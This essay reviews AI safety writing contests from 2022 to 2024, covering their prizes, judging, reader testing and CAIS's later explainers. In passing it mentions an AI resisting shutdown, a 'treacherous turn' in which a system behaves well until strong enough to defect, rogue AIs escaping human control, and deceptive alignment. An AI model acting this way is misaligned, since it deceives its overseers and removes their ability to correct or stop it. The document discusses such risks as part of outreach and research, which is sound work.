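In April 2022 CAIS offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI safety matters. The rules, in *AI Safety Arguments Competition*, allowed one-liners of 25 words or fewer and paragraphs of any length. Each entry had to address policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The organisers also promised that a second contest, for longer "executive summaries", would follow in about a month. The bounty appears to be that second contest, although it did not open until August.

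People could enter as many times as they liked, by posting a comment or filling in a form. They could adapt one another's entries or submit somebody else's words if they named the source. One entrant submitted "Misaligned AGI will turn us off before we can turn it off." Another told the story of ants who invent humans, which also appears in Andrew's explainer for the bounty.

More than 800 submissions arrived. A team of 29 volunteers helped choose the best, and staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then reviewed the selection and checked the facts. CAIS published roughly the top tenth in a spreadsheet, in random order, and noted that many of the submissions came from existing work. The organisers had expected 20 to 40 winners, who would each receive $500 to $1,000 on average. About 80 people won, so the average fell to $250, though individual prizes varied.

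A reader wished the arguments were ranked by how well they worked. One of the organisers replied that CAIS did not have enough data to rank the top 80 or so accurately, and doubted that any objective order existed, since the best argument depends on the audience and the point being discussed. CAIS had tried sorting the arguments by category, but too many fitted several categories.

The answer is reasonable, but the organisers had originally said they would test the arguments on each of the three audiences after the competition and collect feedback, which would have supplied some of the missing data. The results post contains no figures from any such test.

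#### Persuasion and truth

A reader on LessWrong objected that CAIS was paying people to make arguments convincing, which is different from making them true. The reader also disliked that only one side of the question could win money and that the organisers wanted slogans. The reader allowed that the contest might still be worth running, but wanted enough public complaint that nobody would run such contests lightly.

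Some people answered that preventing a catastrophe might require persuading those in power, and that most political movements employ people to write slogans. LessWrong's moderators took the objection seriously enough to move the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade.

An organiser replied that CAIS would not accept misleading arguments and wanted sound arguments that were also effective. This addresses false statements but not omissions, since 80 true sentences can still mislead a reader if they all support the same conclusion.

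Even single sentences were hard to check. One entry on the EA Forum claimed that most AI experts think advanced AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. A reader doubted the claim, which the entrant had taken from Piper's Vox article, a piece CAIS later listed as a model for the bounty. The entrant followed Piper's link to a paper that seemed only to summarise various risks, and could not tell where "most" had come from. The same thread also contains Piper's sentence as a ready-made one-liner for policymakers.

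Readers suggested giving half the money to arguments against worrying about AI, or setting aside part of it for refutations of the arguments people had posted. Someone objected that paying for the other side's rhetoric would cancel out the benefit. Another reader replied that it would not if the better-supported side tended to produce better arguments. The organisers first said they were preparing outreach, not hosting a debate, but later said they would discuss opening the contest to both sides.

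A later contest did pay for sceptical work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $37,500 to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment was less than 1% likely by default, and $25,000 to another arguing that imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy human behaviour, is probably safe. The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays. Open Philanthropy wanted challenges to its own views, while CAIS wanted material for newcomers, so the two organisations had different reasons to pay for disagreement.

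CAIS could easily have borrowed part of the idea. An explainer that presents the best objections and answers them would help a sceptical newcomer more than one that leaves them out. CAIS allowed this in the bounty's rules but did not ask for it.

#### What CAIS made of the entries

In July 2023, Woodside (posting as TW123) wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that the competition had been less useful than he had hoped and that nearly all the submissions were "not very good". CAIS had used some of the ideas and anecdotes.

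He also wrote that CAIS had never intended to use the contest for direct outreach. This is hard to reconcile with the announced goal of producing short material for outreach to policymakers, managers and researchers. The two accounts are more consistent if CAIS always meant the entries as raw material for longer documents. That would fit the announcement's prediction that the best entries would go into executive summaries.

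A prizewinner in the same discussion had not seen policymakers use language resembling the prizewinner's more original entries, but did not expect to be able to tell if they had. Another reader thought the one-liner format had steered people in bad directions and that hostility on LessWrong to outreach had driven away talented writers. Woodside agreed that the controversy had discouraged people who wanted to do advocacy.

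If the reader was right about the format, the bounty was an improvement because it gave writers room to explain a mechanism. But CAIS again advertised on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it recruited from much the same group of people.

### Two contests with published winners

The AI Safety Distillation Contest of 2022 was for students. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, ran a contest with much more prize money for creative work about superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts across a very wide range of tasks. The institute published the results in *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024).

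| Contest | Prizes | Entries | Judging | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments competition, 2022 | $20,000, shared unevenly | Over 800 | 29 volunteers, then CAIS staff | About 80 winning arguments |
| Distillation Contest, 2022 | Two top prizes, six of $500 and nine of $250 | 48 | Five judges, two for each entry | 17 prizes and three honourable mentions |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | One of $20,000 and five of $10,000 | Over 180 | Nine judges, three criteria | Six winners and seven honourable mentions |
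| The bounty, 2022 | Up to ten of $2,000 | Unknown | CAIS, at its discretion | No list found |

About 35% of entries won money in the Distillation Contest, 10% in the arguments competition and 3% in Superintelligence Imagined. Students competed for small prizes in the Distillation Contest, while Superintelligence Imagined offered large ones to artists and film-makers.

#### The Distillation Contest

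The two judges each scored entries for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They could also add unlimited points for an unexpected strength, and they rated each entry out of ten without regard to the other criteria.

Some judges mark more generously than others, so the organiser divided every score by that judge's average. If a judge's average was 40, a score of 50 became 1.25. The organiser then took the entries that both judges had scored above average, ranked them by each judge's adjusted scores, and added each entry's two ranks. The entries with the lowest totals won. The organiser also rechecked entries on which the judges disagreed. One had a wrongly recorded score, and it received $500.

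First prize went to Adam Khoja of the University of California, Berkeley, for an explanation of "selection theorems", a research programme on the kinds of agents that selection pressures tend to produce. Second prize went to Gabriel Wu of Harvard for a piece on how one small change, applied to almost any image, can make an image classifier mislabel it. Both subjects are technical, and the judges all worked in AI alignment, so the contest is better evidence about finding capable students than about reaching the public.

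The organiser judged the contest mainly on those terms. People had put in roughly 130 to 150 hours, which the organiser thought worthwhile if even a few more people went into AI safety careers as a result. Berkeley supplied only five entries, most of them from students who had had no contact with the local effective altruism group. Nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had heard about the contest from flyers on campus. CAIS could have tried something similar with journalism schools or science-writing courses if it wanted writers from outside the forums.

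At most about 30% of the 165 people who filled in the Distillation Contest's interest form submitted anything. The organiser advised others to send regular reminders and to allow more time for judging than they expected to need.

#### Superintelligence Imagined

The Future of Life Institute planned five prizes of $10,000. The judges were so impressed by *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, that the institute added a $20,000 grand prize. In the film, television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why it would be dangerous. This premise gives the characters a reason to ask basic questions.

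Unlike the bounty's flat award, the grand prize paid more for outstanding work. But entrants did not know about the grand prize in advance, so it did not motivate Shepherd's winning entry.

The other winners were a set of magazine covers from the future, an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a video with LEGO animation, a graphic novel, and *The Great Plan*, a multimedia story by Karl von Wendt, who had posted two essays under the bounty's tag in 2022. None of the six winners was a conventional essay, whereas every known declared submission to the bounty was one. The institute had asked for more creative forms, such as video games and graphic novels, and offered prizes large enough for a small team to share.

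The maker of the Bengio video wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. This is rare evidence that a contest produced something that would not otherwise have existed, though it comes from a prizewinner. By contrast, the maker of an 80-minute animated film had started it before the contest and finished it to enter.

The judges gave most weight to how well an entry conveyed the risks to its intended audience, followed by scientific accuracy and how easily the work could spread. Several of their published comments concern length. One judge struggled to stay engaged with the 80-minute film, and two others wanted a 34-minute film cut to around 10 or 15 minutes, or less. The bounty's organisers had treated 30 minutes as a normal upper limit, but essays are easier to skim than films.

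Before the contest, the Future of Life Institute gave entrants a reading list that included three sceptical pieces, because the intended audience might share those doubts. It also suggested that they test a prototype and use the feedback. The results page has no information on how viewers reacted to the winning works.

### How readers react

A contest that pays for public explanations depends on its judges predicting what a newcomer will understand, remember or believe. Neither judges nor the forum readers who commented on the bounty's entries can easily predict this.

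Readers of the arguments competition proposed two ways to test entries. One was to ask people how seriously they took AI risk, on a five-point scale, before and after reading an argument. The other was a multiple-choice test of whether people could correctly describe the views of someone worried about AI. The second seems better suited to explainers, because a reader can understand an argument and still reject it. A frightening but confused piece might do well on the first test and badly on the second.

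In late 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They showed introductory materials to 28 researchers who had published papers at major machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The machine-learning researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written for, and often by, people in their field over more philosophical ones. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best, and a piece by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last.

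With only 28 readers, the exact order means little, and the ratings don't show whether anyone changed their research. But the general preference casts doubt on the organizers' hope that one explainer might suit both machine-learning researchers and intelligent people who knew nothing about the field. Opening with an explanation of what machine learning is may bore the researchers, but other readers may be lost without it.

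Tests on the general public have been much larger. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more.

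This is good evidence against one common fear about publicising existential risk. It is weaker evidence for explainers, because a headline takes seconds to read and people's stated concern can change without their understanding anything. People browsing online may also be less willing than paid survey participants to finish a 20-minute essay.

Testing the entries on readers would have been expensive for the arguments competition but manageable for the bounty. Detecting a modest difference between two texts, such as 0.3 standard deviations on a measure of understanding, takes about 175 readers per text (using the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Testing 80 arguments would take 14,000 readers, or fewer if each person rated several. Testing ten explainers would take 1,750 readers, and paying them $12 an hour for half an hour each would cost $10,500.

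That is more than half of the bounty's prize money, so CAIS could hardly have tested every promising entry on that scale. Asking 20 newcomers to read each of ten finalists would have cost about $1,200 at the same rate. This smaller test would have shown where readers got lost or stopped reading, though it could not have reliably shown which of two good essays was better.

### Prizes or salaries

A prize lets an organisation pay only for work it likes, and it can attract people the organisation would never have thought of hiring. Prizes suit public explanations in one respect, because a student or film-maker with no research record can produce a good one. The Distillation Contest and Superintelligence Imagined both found such people.

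The entrants take most of the risk, though. Superintelligence Imagined received 180 entries, and 174 of them won no money. If each entry took 40 hours, an illustrative figure, the entrants worked 7,200 hours in total. Some of the unpaid entries will have found an audience anyway, and some entrants will have enjoyed making them. Experienced writers may still stop entering if an organisation runs contests repeatedly.

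The organisation also has to read every entry. CAIS needed 29 volunteers to help sort the 800 short arguments, and according to Woodside, most of what they read was poor. A judge who rejects a draft doesn't usually help to improve it, whereas an editor working with a paid writer can fix a slow opening or ask for a missing step. Several of the bounty's known entries had such faults.

The drawback of commissions and salaries is that the organisation must choose the writer before seeing the work. A contest could combine prizes with commissions by paying a few people for promising outlines and then giving them an editor and some test readers.

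### The explainers CAIS wrote itself

CAIS staff wrote their own introductions before, during and after the bounty. In the July 2023 discussion, Hendrycks said he had moved much of his time in 2022 from technical research to writing and outreach because he expected interest in AI to surge. He thought language models would soon be good enough for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine, and even before ChatGPT came out, he had noticed wealthy, well-connected people becoming anxious about AI.

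That summer and autumn he worked on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper for a lay audience. He held the finished paper back until the release of GPT-4, when more people would be paying attention. He said its story apparently polled much better than stories of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Another commenter asked for the numbers and who was polled, but got no answer in the discussion.

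The work closest to what the bounty asked for came out in June 2023. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divided the dangers into four groups:

- Malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm.
- An AI race, where competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
- Organisational risks, where human error and complicated systems make catastrophic accidents more likely.
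- Rogue AIs, where people cannot control systems far more intelligent than themselves.

For each of its four groups of risks, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes specific hazards, tells an illustrative story, outlines an ideal scenario and suggests practical measures. In three of the groups, the risks begin with the behaviour of people and institutions, but most of the bounty's known entrants had concentrated on the fourth.

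Hendrycks said he began the overview in the winter of 2022–23, after seeing that CAIS "could not crowdsource AI risk writing to the community through contests". He did not mention the bounty by name, and the only contest on his list of projects was the arguments competition, so the remark doesn't show what he thought of the explainers CAIS received or whether they led him to write his own.

Hendrycks described the overview as partly a synthesis of the earlier competition's submissions, "so fortunately the competition did not go to waste". He had a usable draft by April 2023 but decided to restructure it, which meant rewriting and lengthening it. A year later the Future of Life Institute put the overview on the reading list for its own contest.

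Hendrycks was also preparing a textbook, *An Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for generalists who did not want a PhD-level course in machine learning. He told readers who wanted more such material that CAIS was short of money and was raising funds to hire a writer.
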